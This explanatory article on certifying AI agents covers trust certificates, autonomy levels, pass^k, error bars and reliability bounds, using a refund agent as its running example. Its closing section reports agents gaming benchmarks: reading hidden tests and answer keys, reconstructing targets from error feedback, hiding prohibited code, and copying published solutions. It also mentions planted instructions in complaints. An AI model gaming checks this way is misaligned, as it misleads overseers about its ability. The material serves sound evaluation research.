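- Γ is the set of governance constraints, the outside rules that bind its decisions, such as consumer law on returns.
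- Λ is the autonomy level. At L0 the agent only makes suggestions. At L1 it proposes a plan for a person to approve. At L2 it acts within set bounds and refers uncertain cases to someone, and at L3 it acts alone and reports afterwards.

A run complies with the envelope only if every step does. If an agent looks up the right order and applies the policy correctly but then pays the customer twice, the run does not comply.

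The paper derives the tests from an ontology, which is a structured description of an industry's concepts, rules and measures. For each rule, the procedure generates at least one case in which the agent should apply the rule and one in which it should detect a violation. If the rule contains a number, the procedure adds cases just above and below it. For the refund agent's $100 limit, these would be requests for $99.99 and $100.01. For each business measure, the procedure tests whether the agent calculates and interprets it correctly. For each permitted action, it generates attacks, such as a message meant to persuade the agent to skip a check. Finally, it removes duplicate cases.

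One advantage of this method is that the certifier can calculate how many of the rules the tests reach:

> coverage = rules tested by at least one scenario ÷ all rules in the description

This figure measures coverage only of what is in the description. If nobody wrote down the rule about opened cosmetics, the tests can reach 100% coverage without checking it.

The resulting Trust Certificate contains the envelope, each scenario and its result, the verdict, the time, and a digital signature that ties the certificate to one version of the agent. An agent that passes at least 95% of the scenarios is Approved, and one that passes fewer than 80% is Rejected. Any other agent is Conditional, and a person has to review it before deployment.

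These verdicts do not fit the definition of the envelope very well, because safety properties are supposed to hold on every run but the verdict depends on the overall pass rate. If the refund agent failed ten of 200 scenarios by paying the same customer twice in each, it would still score 95% and be Approved. A certifier using this scheme would need a separate rule for the safety properties, such as rejecting an agent after a single observed violation.

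The paper's evaluation compared four ways of generating test scenarios with a language model: giving it only the agent's role and industry, a grid of invented user types and scenario categories, excerpts from the ontology as plain text, or the structured ontology itself. The model wrote 1,800 scenarios for financial services and healthcare in the United States and Vietnam. The same model, used separately, then judged how many of 125 legal requirements the scenarios tested. The evaluation did not test whether certified agents behave well in deployment.

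Scenarios from the structured ontology covered 48.3% of the requirements, against 33.1% for the grid of user types. This difference also appeared when two other models wrote the scenarios, which is some evidence that the ontology improves coverage over one common alternative. Plain excerpts covered about 45% and the bare prompt about 41%, and neither difference from the ontology was statistically reliable. The ontology's scenarios were also no better at detecting faults that the researchers had planted in agents. Even the ontology left about half of the requirements untested, although the certificate is supposed to require 95% coverage.

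No agent in the pilot reached the 95% pass rate either. The paper calls its thresholds illustrative, since nobody has calibrated them against incidents in deployment, and much of the surrounding system is still only proposed. The lead author founded the company whose platform the study evaluates, and one author designed both the ontology and the checklist for measuring coverage. The paper discloses all this, but independent researchers would have to repeat the work before a certifier could rely on it.

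### Autonomy certificates

The last part of the envelope, the autonomy level, is the whole content of the certificate proposed in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. The essay defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user, and it treats this as a choice separate from the agent's capability. A very capable refund agent can still ask before every payment. The essay names its five levels after the user's role:

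- L1, operator: the owner handles the complaint and calls on the agent for help, perhaps to find an order.
- L2, collaborator: the owner and the agent divide the work, and she can take over the agent's part at any time.
- L3, consultant: the agent plans and acts, asking for her views along the way. She can request changes but may have no way to take over.
- L4, approver: the agent involves her only when it is stuck or needs permission for something consequential, such as a large refund.
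- L5, observer: the agent works alone, and she can only read its logs or switch it off.

(These levels do not match the L0 to L3 of the Trust Certificate. "L2" means close collaboration on one scale and independent action within bounds on the other, so a certificate has to name its scale.)

An autonomy certificate sets the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its technical specification and its environment. It does not measure the agent's accuracy. The shop would learn from an L4 certificate that the refund agent seeks approval for consequential payments, but not how many of its proposed payments are correct.

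Under the essay's proposal, a third party would certify agents. This could be a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as METR, or a company. The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", a structured argument with evidence that the agent behaves at the stated level and no higher. The certifier would then check that claim with private tests.

For those tests the essay suggests an "assisted evaluation". The agent first attempts the tasks without help. If its success rate is below a chosen threshold, a person or another AI gives it the kind of help typical of L4, then L3, and so on until it succeeds. The least help that suffices determines its level. This procedure seems to measure how much help the agent needs to do well, whereas the certificate limits how far it acts on its own. A refund agent that never consults anyone and often pays the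 wrong people would fail the first round and might end up at L3, although nothing in its design makes it wait for help. To support a ceiling, the issuer would need to check what the agent does with and without help available, and whether the software prevents it from going ahead alone.

The protection a ceiling gives also depends on the user. According to the essay, an L4 agent may be about as risky as an L5 agent if it needs only a simple approval, and the essay lists "meaningless rubber stamping" among the open problems. If the shop's employee approves forty refunds in two minutes, the certified level is still correct, but the approvals provide little oversight.

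### Choosing representative tasks

Once the agent and its envelope are fixed, the certifier has to choose the tasks. In measurement theory, a test has content validity if its tasks adequately cover the work it is supposed to measure. A driving test held entirely in an empty car park would lack content validity, even if the examiner scored it carefully. Reid and colleagues treat this kind of question as central to assessing agents. They recommend combining several methods and testing in stages that gradually expose the organisation to more possible harm, because no single method is valid enough by itself.

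The benchmark needs some tasks for each type of request inside the envelope, and the rule-by-rule procedure is a reasonable way to find them. But that procedure treats a rule that comes up every day the same as one that comes up once a year, so the success rate may not be representative even when coverage is high.

Qi and colleagues call the mismatch between a benchmark's tasks and the situations an agent meets in deployment the "representativeness gap". In a qualitative audit of seven well-known benchmarks, they judged that none had operating constraints, social context or the seriousness of consequences as a core target, and that none covered social context meaningfully.

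Their experiment shows how much the choice of scenarios can affect a score. Without the added safeguards, Llama-3.1-70B passed all 26 scenarios about legitimate everyday requests but only three of the 22 about staying within its permissions. An evaluator could give the same system any score from 14% to 100% by changing the proportions of these two kinds of scenario.

To choose better proportions, Qi and colleagues would divide possible situations into regions by features such as the type of task, the tools involved, the length of the interaction and the severity of a mistake. The evaluator would use deployment logs, incident reports, collections of known attacks and expert judgement to estimate how often each region comes up and how much harm a failure there would do. The sample should also include situations that combine several difficulties, such as an angry customer who has a valid claim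 and has pasted in an email containing a hidden instruction.

Choosing tasks by frequency gives a different sample from choosing them by severity. If one request in a thousand involves a forged receipt, a sample that mirrors the shop's requests would need thousands of tasks to include more than a few forgeries. A certifier therefore has good reason to include a larger share of them. But if it also gives them extra weight in the score, the result no longer estimates the share of requests the agent gets right, as Qi and colleagues recognise. It would be clearer to report a success rate for ordinary work and a separate result for rare, serious cases.

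Qi and colleagues have not yet shown that their sampling works in practice. They wrote all their scenarios for a simulated environment rather than drawing them from any deployment's records. Sampling for a certificate that covers many shops is also difficult because there is no single deployment to represent.

### Adjusting a score to a shop's own requests

One way around this is to publish a success rate for each type of task and let each shop combine them. If wᵢ is the share of the shop's requests that are of type i, and pᵢ is the agent's success rate on that type, then

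> expected success = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ = Σ wᵢpᵢ

where the shares add up to 1.

Suppose the refund agent decides 95% of simple requests correctly and 60% of disputed ones, in which the customer and the records disagree. In a shop where 80% of requests are simple, the expected success rate is

> 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.88

In a shop where half of them are disputed, it is

> 0.50 × 0.95 + 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.775

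With a thousand requests a month, the first shop should expect 120 wrong decisions and the second 225, from the same agent with the same test results. Each ten-point increase in the percentage of disputed requests lowers the rate of correct decisions by 3.5 points. An owner who wanted at least 90% correct overall could accept the agent only if no more than about one request in seven was disputed. She could not work this out from a certificate that gave only a single overall figure.

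This also means the certifier doesn't have to match anyone's mix of cases when testing. If 200 tasks were split 80/20, only 40 would be disputed cases, even though the agent is weakest on them. The certifier could instead use 100 of each kind and apply the weights afterwards. The statistics of repeated runs determine how many attempts each task needs.

The calculation fails when the shop receives a type of request that nobody tested. Suppose 10% of the shop's requests are untested gift cases, where the person asking for the refund did not pay, and the agent is expected to get 88% of the other requests right. Its overall success rate could be anywhere from 79.2%, if it gets every gift case wrong, to 89.2%, if it gets them all right. Narrowing that range requires testing gift cases, because reweighting uses only the results for types already tested.

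The formula also assumes that requests of a given type are about as hard in the shop as in the test, and it fails when they are not. The test's customers may explain themselves clearly, while the shop's send blurred photographs and change their story halfway through. The agent might then get 40% of the disputed requests right instead of 60%, and the first shop's rate would be 84%, not 88%. The owner could not tell this from the test results. Splitting "disputed" into narrower types can help, but each new type needs enough tasks of its own, and the shop has to sort its requests the same way the certifier did.

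The weights can also change after the agent starts work. Dishonest customers may learn which stories get money out of it and tell them more often, so the requests it handles worst become more common. A mix based on last year's complaints would not reflect this.

### Shared benchmarks and tests for one deployment

A shop could avoid most of these problems by testing the agent on its own past complaints, if it had enough of them and someone to run the tests. General benchmarks spread the cost of testing and allow comparisons between vendors, but their tasks don't match any particular shop's, and vendors can train their agents to do well on them.

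McGregor, Nathani and colleagues (2025) try to get some of the benefits of both in *Agentic Product Maturity Ladder V0.1*. They developed the ladder for MLCommons, a consortium that produces shared AI benchmarks. They assume that thousands of tasks would need good benchmarks and that nobody can afford to build them all at once, so they propose to test agents on each task in stages and to build the next benchmark only when an agent looks ready for it.

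| Level | What the tests ask | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| R0, research grade | Might an agent be able to do the task? | It scores well on a research benchmark |
| R1, capable | Can it do the task in usual circumstances? | It decides ordinary refunds correctly |
| R2, bounded | Does it keep to its intended task? | It declines to give legal advice |
| R3, confidential, controlled and robust | Does it protect private data, follow its user's direction and cope with unusual cases? | It handles an order that arrived in two parcels, one of them empty |
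| R4, secure | Does it withstand attack and misuse? | It ignores an instruction hidden in a complaint |
| R5, reliable | Is it predictable, and does it explain itself? | It gives the same reasons for the same decision |

The three parts of R3 can be tested in parallel, and an agent that fails a basic level does not go on to the more advanced ones.

The step from R0 to R1 reflects a distinction between research benchmarks, which scientists build to study or improve agents, and product benchmarks, which are meant to inform buyers. McGregor and colleagues argue that poor results on a research benchmark are good evidence that agents cannot yet do a task, but good results are weak evidence that they can, since an agent may exploit some feature of the benchmark. MLCommons gives the invented example of a stock-management agent that scores 95% on a research benchmark and 54% on the product benchmark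 for the same task. MLCommons would share only some information about product benchmarks and replace their data periodically to make them harder to train for.

In version 0.1, dated December 2025, McGregor and colleagues placed four real tasks on the ladder. Three remained at R0: airline booking, online retail orders and technical support for mobile phones. The airline task includes refunds and the retail task includes returns, so both are close to the shop's problem. For these three, McGregor and colleagues looked at how often an agent passed four runs in a row. The fourth task, managing a simulated vending-machine business, was possibly ready for R1. Agents have improved quickly since then, so these placements may be out of date. Moving a task up also depends on qualitative judgement. At the time, McGregor and colleagues knew of no benchmark rigorous enough for any level above R0, so the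 ladder was mostly a plan for certification-quality tests.

The order of the levels suits the people who pay for benchmarks better than it suits some buyers. Attacking an agent that cannot do its job would waste money, and McGregor and colleagues add that an agent which is not yet bounded, confidential or robust is rarely secure. But from its first day, a refund agent talks to strangers who want money. If a vendor advertised an R1 result, the shop would learn that the agent can handle honest customers, but not whether it can handle dishonest ones. For this task, a certifier should probably refuse to issue a certificate below R4.

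McGregor and colleagues intend the shared tests to narrow a long list of products to a few candidates, which the buyer then examines with her own acceptance tests. A small shop could realistically do this. The owner could weight the published success rates by her own mix of requests and discard the agents that fall short. She could then use her few dozen past complaints to test the remaining agents on the gift returns and loyalty points that the shared benchmark left out.

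## Running the tests repeatedly and counting the failures

The quickest way to test the refund agent is to run each task once and report the share it passes. Most papers on agents do this, but a certifier needs more than one run per task, because an agent that passes a task once may fail it the next time. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of office work in web-based business software, includes a task about reimbursing expenses. An agent running a Qwen model scored 0.80 on it in one run and 0.10 in another, while an agent running Gemini scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70. A laboratory that ran the task once with each agent could have ranked either one higher.

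Over hundreds of tasks, good and bad luck partly cancel out. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much luck is left. They combined three models with two scaffolds and two settings, and ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The best and worst runs of the same combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. A vendor who runs a benchmark once and announces a three-point improvement may just have had a lucky run.

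Part of the variation arises because a language model chooses its words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the model should always choose the most likely continuation. Bjarnason and colleagues found that scores varied even at zero, because the servers that run a model group requests and round numbers slightly differently each time. Two attempts often diverge within the first few percent of their text, and a small early difference can lead the agent to a different solution. Setting the temperature to zero can also change the agent's ability. One agent solved 31.4% of the problems at its recommended setting and 20.4% at zero. A laboratory that tested at zero to get more consistent results would therefore be testing the agent at a setting the customer will not use.

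### pass@k and pass^k

If the laboratory runs each task several times, it can report two numbers besides the average success rate. The first, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. The second, pass^k, is the chance that all k succeed. Both are averaged over the tasks, and both equal the average success rate when k is 1.

pass@k suits programming, where a developer can generate several solutions and use automated tests to pick out one that works. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, proposed pass^k for work like customer service, where the agent has to get it right every time. Their benchmark gives an agent a policy, a database and a customer played by a language model, and its retail tasks include returns and exchanges.

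Suppose agents A and B both have an average success rate of 90%. A always solves the same 90% of tasks and never solves the others. B has a 90% chance of solving any task on each attempt, so its chance of solving a given task eight times in a row is 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| pass@8 | 0.90 | above 0.999 |
| pass^8 | 0.90 | 0.43 |

One run per task would not distinguish these agents, but the difference matters to the shop owner. If she can find out which requests A gets wrong, she can send those to an employee and let A decide the rest. B could get any request wrong. If B correctly refuses a dishonest customer, he can also ask again, and in eight attempts he has a 57% chance of at least one wrong decision in his favour. Asking A again would not help him, although if he found a request that A wrongly grants, he could use it every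 time.

pass^8 is easy to misread as the chance of eight good decisions in a row at the shop. It refers to eight attempts at the same task. If eight customers arrive with different, randomly chosen requests, both agents have a 43% chance of deciding all eight correctly, because each request has a 90% chance of being one that A can solve.

Estimating these numbers takes some care. If an agent succeeds in c of K attempts at a task, the unbiased estimate for that task is

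> pass^k = C(c, k) / C(K, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For an agent that succeeds nine times out of ten, this gives a pass^8 of 9/45 = 0.20, whereas raising the observed 90% to the eighth power gives 0.43. The lower figure looks harsh, but agent B would get ten out of ten on about a third of tasks, each of which counts as 1, and across many tasks the estimates average out to the correct 0.43. The shortcut is too high on average for pass^k. For pass@k it is too low, as *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows. The formula also needs at least k attempts, so a laboratory cannot estimate pass^8 from five runs.

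Real agents fall somewhere between A and B. One agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested had a success rate of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. If it had the same 34.4% chance on every task, its pass@5 would be about 88% and its pass^5 about 0.5%. So it must solve some tasks nearly always, others hardly ever, and the rest on some attempts but not others. In 2024, Yao and colleagues found that an agent running GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of attempts at the retail tasks, but its pass^8 was only about 25%.

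### The Princeton reliability study

pass^k tells the owner nothing about what happens when a customer words a request differently or the payment tool stops responding. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, try to cover such cases as well. The researchers, who work at Princeton University, surveyed how engineers assess aircraft, nuclear plants, cars and other systems whose failures can kill people. They identified four recurring concerns and devised twelve metrics for agents.

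| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| | Trajectory, distribution | Whether the runs use the same kinds of action equally often |
| | Trajectory, sequence | Whether the actions come in the same order |
| | Resource | Whether cost, time and number of calls stay similar |
| Robustness | Fault | How accuracy holds up when tools time out or return errors |
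| | Environment | How it holds up when data formats or tool interfaces change |
| | Prompt | How it holds up when someone rewords the task |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether the agent succeeds 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence |
| | Discrimination | Whether it reports more confidence on the tasks it gets right |
| | Brier score | The average squared difference between confidence and result |
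| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| | Harm severity | How serious the violations are when it does break one |

For outcome consistency, let p̂ₜ be the share of runs of task t that succeed. Over T tasks,

> outcome consistency = (1/T) Σ (2p̂ₜ − 1)²

A task counts as 1 if all its runs agree, even if they all fail. It counts as 0.36 if four runs out of five succeed, and 0.04 if three do. Agent A would score 1 and agent B, with enough runs, 0.64. With only five runs per task, B would score 0.71 on average, because on some tasks all five runs agree by luck. Even an agent that tossed a coin for every case would average 0.2. So scores are comparable only if they come from the same number of runs.

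Consistency scores also have to come from the same formula. Rabanser and colleagues thank four readers for spotting a mistake in how an earlier version calculated outcome consistency. Princeton's *Methodology*, the guide to the study's online dashboard, had a different formula in March 2026. That formula gives zero to every task with mixed results, so a task with four successes in five runs scores the same as one with three. A certifier who required a minimum consistency score would also have to specify the formula.

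Prompt robustness is a ratio with a ceiling of 1:

> prompt robustness = min(accuracy on reworded tasks / accuracy on original tasks, 1)

If the refund agent decides 90% of the original requests correctly and 72% of the reworded ones, it scores 0.8.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used GAIA, a benchmark of 165 questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. They also used 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, leaving out the rest because other researchers had found errors in them. The agents attempted each task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. GPT-4o rewrote each task in five ways to imitate real users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. In other runs the researchers made tools fail or changed details, such as writing "14:00:00"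 as "2:00 PM". After each task the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o judged from the record whether the agent had broken any rules.

Accuracy rose a good deal over these two years of models, but overall reliability rose only a little, improving moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents often failed tasks they had solved in another run, and smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can approach a task in more ways and therefore vary more. Most agents chose similar kinds of action each time but took them in a different order.

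Nearly all the models coped well with failing tools and changed formats, but the fault test may have been easy. Faults occur in 20% of calls, but in the published pseudocode the software retries up to three times, with a rising chance of success, so only about 2% of calls would end in an error that the agent has to deal with. Rewording hurt performance more, by an amount that varied widely between models. The drops were larger on GAIA, where a slightly different reading of a question can lead the agent to a different search.

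Recent models, Anthropic's in particular, report confidence closer to their actual success rates than earlier models did, although most remain badly overconfident on the airline tasks. They also break fewer rules. The most common violation on the airline tasks is charging or refunding the wrong amount, which is the mistake a shop would worry about most. Discrimination improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA. Even on the airline tasks, most models' confidence was no better than chance for picking out the cases to hand to a person, though Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better.

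The study's overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. It leaves out safety because an average can hide a rare disaster. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does something catastrophic the other 1%. They calculate safety as

> safety = 1 − (chance of a violation × average severity of violations)

with severity running from 0.25 for a minor violation to 1 for a serious one. The agent in their example would score 0.99. If safety were one of four equally weighted parts of the average, its catastrophes would lower the total by only 0.0025. They therefore recommend treating any deterioration in safety as a reason to stop. Even the separate safety score can mislead, because an agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks also scores 0.99. A certifier would do better to publish the number of violations at each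 level of severity.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that repeated testing is still needed because current agents are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks, and until they reach it, two equally accurate agents can fail in very different ways. Better models might eventually make this testing unnecessary, since an agent that never made a mistake would also be perfectly consistent.

The study used one scaffold for each of its two benchmarks, and another scaffold might have produced a different profile. It includes no model released after May 2026, so it does not cover GPT-6 Astra. A language model judged the violations and could have made mistakes. Running the agents at temperature zero may have made them look more consistent than they are at the settings people use. The researchers also excluded deliberate attacks, which matter a great deal for an agent that pays out money. The study is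 stronger evidence that accuracy and reliability can diverge than of how reliable any present-day agent would be in a shop.

### More attempts or more tasks

A laboratory can afford only so many runs and has to divide them between new tasks and further attempts at the same ones. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's tasks as a random sample of all the tasks that could have been in it. The uncertainty in the average score then has two sources:

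> variance of the average = B/T + W/(TK)

T is the number of tasks and K is the number of attempts at each. The between-task variance, B, reflects how much the agent's true success rate differs from task to task. The within-task variance, W, reflects how much the results of repeated attempts at the same task differ. More attempts at each task reduce only the term containing W.

For an agent with a 95% success rate, B and W add up to 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. Suppose B is 0.03 and W is 0.0175. The table gives the margin of error at 95% confidence for several ways of testing the refund agent.

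| Tasks | Attempts at each | Total runs | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 200 | ±3.0 points |
| 200 | 10 | 2,000 | ±2.5 points |
| 200 | 100 | 20,000 | ±2.4 points |
| 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 | ±1.0 point |

The refund certificate was based on ten attempts at each of 200 tasks. If the agent passed exactly 95% of those attempts, its true rate could plausibly be 92.5%. Another 18,000 runs of the same tasks would hardly narrow the range of plausible rates, whereas running 2,000 different tasks once each would narrow it a lot without any extra runs. But writing new tasks takes much more work than repeating old ones, and only repetition can show whether the agent is more like A or like B.

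Miller considers a case where the agent's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the tasks. Compared with one attempt per task, two attempts reduce the variance by a third and four halve it, but no number of attempts can reduce it by more than two thirds. The number of attempts worth making depends on the task. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports 432 experimental combinations with five runs each, and the confidence intervals were still wide. Its measure of agreement between repeated runs was 0.86 overall but only 0.73 for an astronomy task about estimating redshift.

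For the Princeton study, the small number of airline tasks is a bigger problem than the number of attempts. If an agent solved 80% of the 26 tasks and gave the same result every time, its score would still have a margin of error of about 15 points either way.

The formula assumes that the tasks are independent. If the laboratory made its 200 tasks from twenty customer stories by changing names and amounts, an agent that misunderstands one story will probably fail all ten versions. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which allow for such groups. In a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered error was three times the error calculated as if the questions were independent. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for these calculations, attributes this figure to repeated sampling of the same question, but Miller obtained it from groups of related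 questions. Counting ten attempts at one task as ten separate tasks would also wrongly treat related results as independent.

Because all the laboratory's runs share the same computers, no way of dividing them will show how much the results depend on those computers. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, scores on a benchmark of command-line tasks differed by 6 percentage points between the set-ups with the most and the least computing resources. A certifier should therefore record the computing resources the agent had, or test it on more than one set-up.

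### How much a clean record proves

For the worst mistakes, such as paying the same customer twice, the owner wants to know the highest failure rate consistent with the test results. If the laboratory runs the agent 300 times and sees no double payment, the true rate could still be above zero. An agent that pays twice in one case out of a thousand would probably complete 300 runs without a double payment.

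If the failure rate is p, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually reject any rate that would have made the observed result less than 5% likely. The highest rate that survives is the solution of

> (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. So 300 clean runs support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%, and 3,000 support a claim that it is below 0.1%. To claim that the agent fails less than once in 10,000 cases, the laboratory needs about 30,000 clean runs. At a thousand requests a month, that is two and a half years of the shop's business.

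With one failure, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and claiming "below 1%" takes about 475 runs. The laboratory must also decide before it starts how many runs to do and how many failures to allow. Suppose it plans to pass an agent that has no failures in 300 runs, but after a single failure it continues to 473 runs and passes the agent if there are no more. An agent that really fails 1% of the time then has about a 7.5% chance of passing, instead of the 5% that the certificate implies.

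These runs have to be independent and drawn from the kind of requests the claim is about. Ten attempts at each of 30 tasks also make 300 runs, but if the agent does the same thing on every attempt at a task, the laboratory has learned about only 30 cases, and the bound is about 10% instead of 1%.

### Retakes

Every test that relies on a sample will sometimes pass an agent that should have failed. Suppose a laboratory asks for 230 clean runs. An agent that fails 1% of the time has a 10% chance of managing that by luck. If its vendor can try ten times, and the attempts are independent, the chance of passing at least once is

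> 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65

The vendor can then show customers a genuine certificate from a laboratory that followed its rules every time. The vendor doesn't need to intend any deceit, because a company that tests every minor update and publishes the best result has made the same kind of selection.

Medical researchers deal with a similar problem by pre-registering trials, which means publishing the plan before the trial begins. For an agent, the plan would specify the exact version, how the laboratory will draw the tasks, the number of runs, what counts as a failure, the passing requirement and when testing stops. The vendor then cannot choose rules to suit the results. A vendor could still register ten separate attempts, so the laboratory also has to report every attempt it began, including those the vendor abandoned.

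Reporting every attempt exposes a lucky pass. If the laboratory completes all ten attempts, an agent that fails 1% of the time will fail in about 23 of the 2,300 runs, and anyone who adds up the results can see this. Alternatively, the certifier can require more clean runs per attempt. To keep the total chance of a lucky pass at 10% over ten attempts, it has to reduce the chance on each one to about 1%, which for this agent means about 450 clean runs instead of 230. The register has to include every laboratory, since a vendor could otherwise take each attempt to a different one.

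A vendor who has repaired a real fault deserves another test, and a ban on retakes would discourage repairs. But the laboratory should treat the repaired agent as a new version and give it new tasks, because the vendor may have fixed only the cases it saw fail. Private rehearsals are less of a concern than they might seem, because a vendor who tests ten versions and submits the luckiest does not carry that luck into a fresh official test. A good fit to particular tasks can carry over, though, if the official test reuses them.

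### Failures too rare to find by testing

Some failures are so harmful that one in 10,000 would be far too many. Rabanser and colleagues cite aviation's target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. To support a claim that a system meets this target by testing alone, it would have to run for about three billion hours without a catastrophe. Ten thousand copies running day and night would need 34 years.

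Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, made this argument about software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered two ways to avoid such lengthy testing. Engineers could repair faults as they find them, but the remaining faults would appear so rarely that measuring how rare they are would still take too long. Or several teams could write the same program and multiply the failure rates, so that three programs that each fail once in a thousand cases would all fail together once in a billion. The multiplication is valid only if the programs fail independently, and confirming this at such low rates would again take an impossible amount of testing.

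In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini asked what a person should believe after seeing a clean record, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If she starts with no idea of the failure rate and the system works for some period, the chance that it will work for another period of the same length is only about one half. For separate runs, if she starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely and then sees n clean runs,

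> chance that the next m runs are all clean = (n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

After 300 clean runs, the refund agent has a 50% chance of handling the next 300 requests without a failure, and a 23% chance of handling a month of 1,000 requests without one. The owner would need about 19,000 clean runs to be 95% confident of a month without failures.

If she already has evidence equivalent to 18,700 clean runs, another 300 will bring her to 95% confidence, but nearly all of that confidence will come from the earlier evidence. Littlewood and Strigini argued that a modest test can justify extreme confidence only if the tester already had good reason to be almost that confident.

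One source is the agent's design. An engineer can read the code that enforces the $100 limit and check that the agent has no other route to the shop's money. This is better evidence about the size of payments than thousands of test runs.

Knowing when failures are likely also reduces the number of test runs needed. Suppose one request in a thousand comes with a forged receipt, and the agent passes 300 test cases with forgeries. Its failure rate on forgeries is then below 1%, so wrong payments caused by forged receipts should affect fewer than one request in 100,000. Ordinary sampling would need 300,000 clean runs to show the same. This estimate depends on the laboratory's forgeries resembling real ones and on forgeries staying rare, and it doesn't cover causes of failure that nobody has thought of.

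A second check can reduce the rate further. If the agent approves one bad request in a hundred, and an employee misses one in a hundred of those, only one bad request in 10,000 gets through. The laboratory has to measure the employee's miss rate on requests the agent wrongly approved, because requests that fool the agent may also fool people. Reid and colleagues' warning about agents that check each other applies here too. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites experiments in which agents running the same model tended to fail together.

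Pan, Hong and Xie think that established engineering methods can be adapted to agents. Laboratories could feed an agent difficult inputs and faulty data to bring out rare failures sooner, and track whether failures become less frequent as developers make repairs. A written "reliability case" would then set out the evidence, the conditions it applies to, and the changes that would make it out of date. Rabanser and colleagues are more cautious about how much of the classical theory applies to agents. The theory requires a clear definition of failure, a known distribution of demands and stated operating conditions, and they think researchers have not yet settled any of these for agents. All three are easier to specify when an agent works in a narrow range of conditions, so a certifier can say more about an agent that handles refunds than about a general assistant.

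The owner can also limit the harm from each failure so that a failure rate she can test for is acceptable. With a $100 limit on each payment, wrong payments on 1% of a thousand monthly requests would cost her at most $1,000 a month, and a few hundred independent runs without a failure can support that 1% bound. If the agent could also delete the shop's order records, no practical number of runs would show that it never will, and it would be easier to remove that permission.

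## Checking that a pass was earned

A success rate calculated from repeated runs is accurate only if the recorded passes and failures are genuine. A laboratory can correctly count 1,900 passes in 2,000 attempts and still report the wrong success rate, because the answer key may contain mistakes or the agent may have found the key and copied from it. More runs don't fix either problem. An agent that copies the answers will do so every time, so it will look extremely reliable.

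### Where a score can go wrong

Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, argue that a score supports a claim about an agent's ability only if the agent needs that ability to earn the score. They call this condition protocol validity. The protocol is everything that lies between the task and the score, and it has four parts:

> P = {E, I, S, V}

E is the environment the agent works in, I is the flow of information to the agent, and S is the rule that assigns credit. V is verification, the evidence that the agent earned the credit in the intended way. Cases from the paper can illustrate a failure in each part.

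One programming task was to repair Ansible, a tool for managing servers. The environment was at fault because the agent could open a folder containing the finished repair and the hidden tests. The agent read both, submitted the known repair, and confirmed that every changed file matched the original. In a task from EdgeBench, another benchmark, the fault was in the information flow. The evaluator reported the error on each case after every submission, and over more than 400 submissions these reports were enough to reconstruct the hidden targets. A refund test would leak in the same way if it showed the agent how far each payment was from the correct amount.

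Scoring can fail without any cheating. One agent was supposed to summarise a book chapter but stopped after reading it, and the benchmark gave its empty submission full marks. In a second EdgeBench task, the check for cheating failed because it did not cover the baseline code, so the agent moved the prohibited code there.

A shortcut that nobody used does not make a pass unearned. Shao and colleagues look for evidence that the protocol exposed a shortcut, that the agent used it (or that the scorer gave undeserved credit by itself), and that the score rose as a result. Where they have a fair comparison, they measure the inflation as

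> G = S_exploit − S_intended

which is the score with the shortcut minus the score on the same task without it. In one demonstration, the task was to work out from data which variables cause which. The software that produced the data always listed causes before effects. An agent that assumed this order scored 0.639 instead of 0.018, so G was 0.621, and nothing in its code looked improper.

The researchers applied their method to records of 2,385 runs, using a language model as the judge. The worst case was Frontier Science, a set of research problems, where 331 of 494 passing runs (67%) passed by using a shortcut. Usually the agent had found the paper the problem came from and copied its solution. The paper also reports 66.7% for AutoLab, a set of engineering and research tasks, but that is the share of tasks where a shortcut was available, and in some of them the agent did the work without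 using it. The researchers picked five of the other groups of runs because they looked suspicious, so the audit does not show how common unearned passes are in general.

### Errors in the tests

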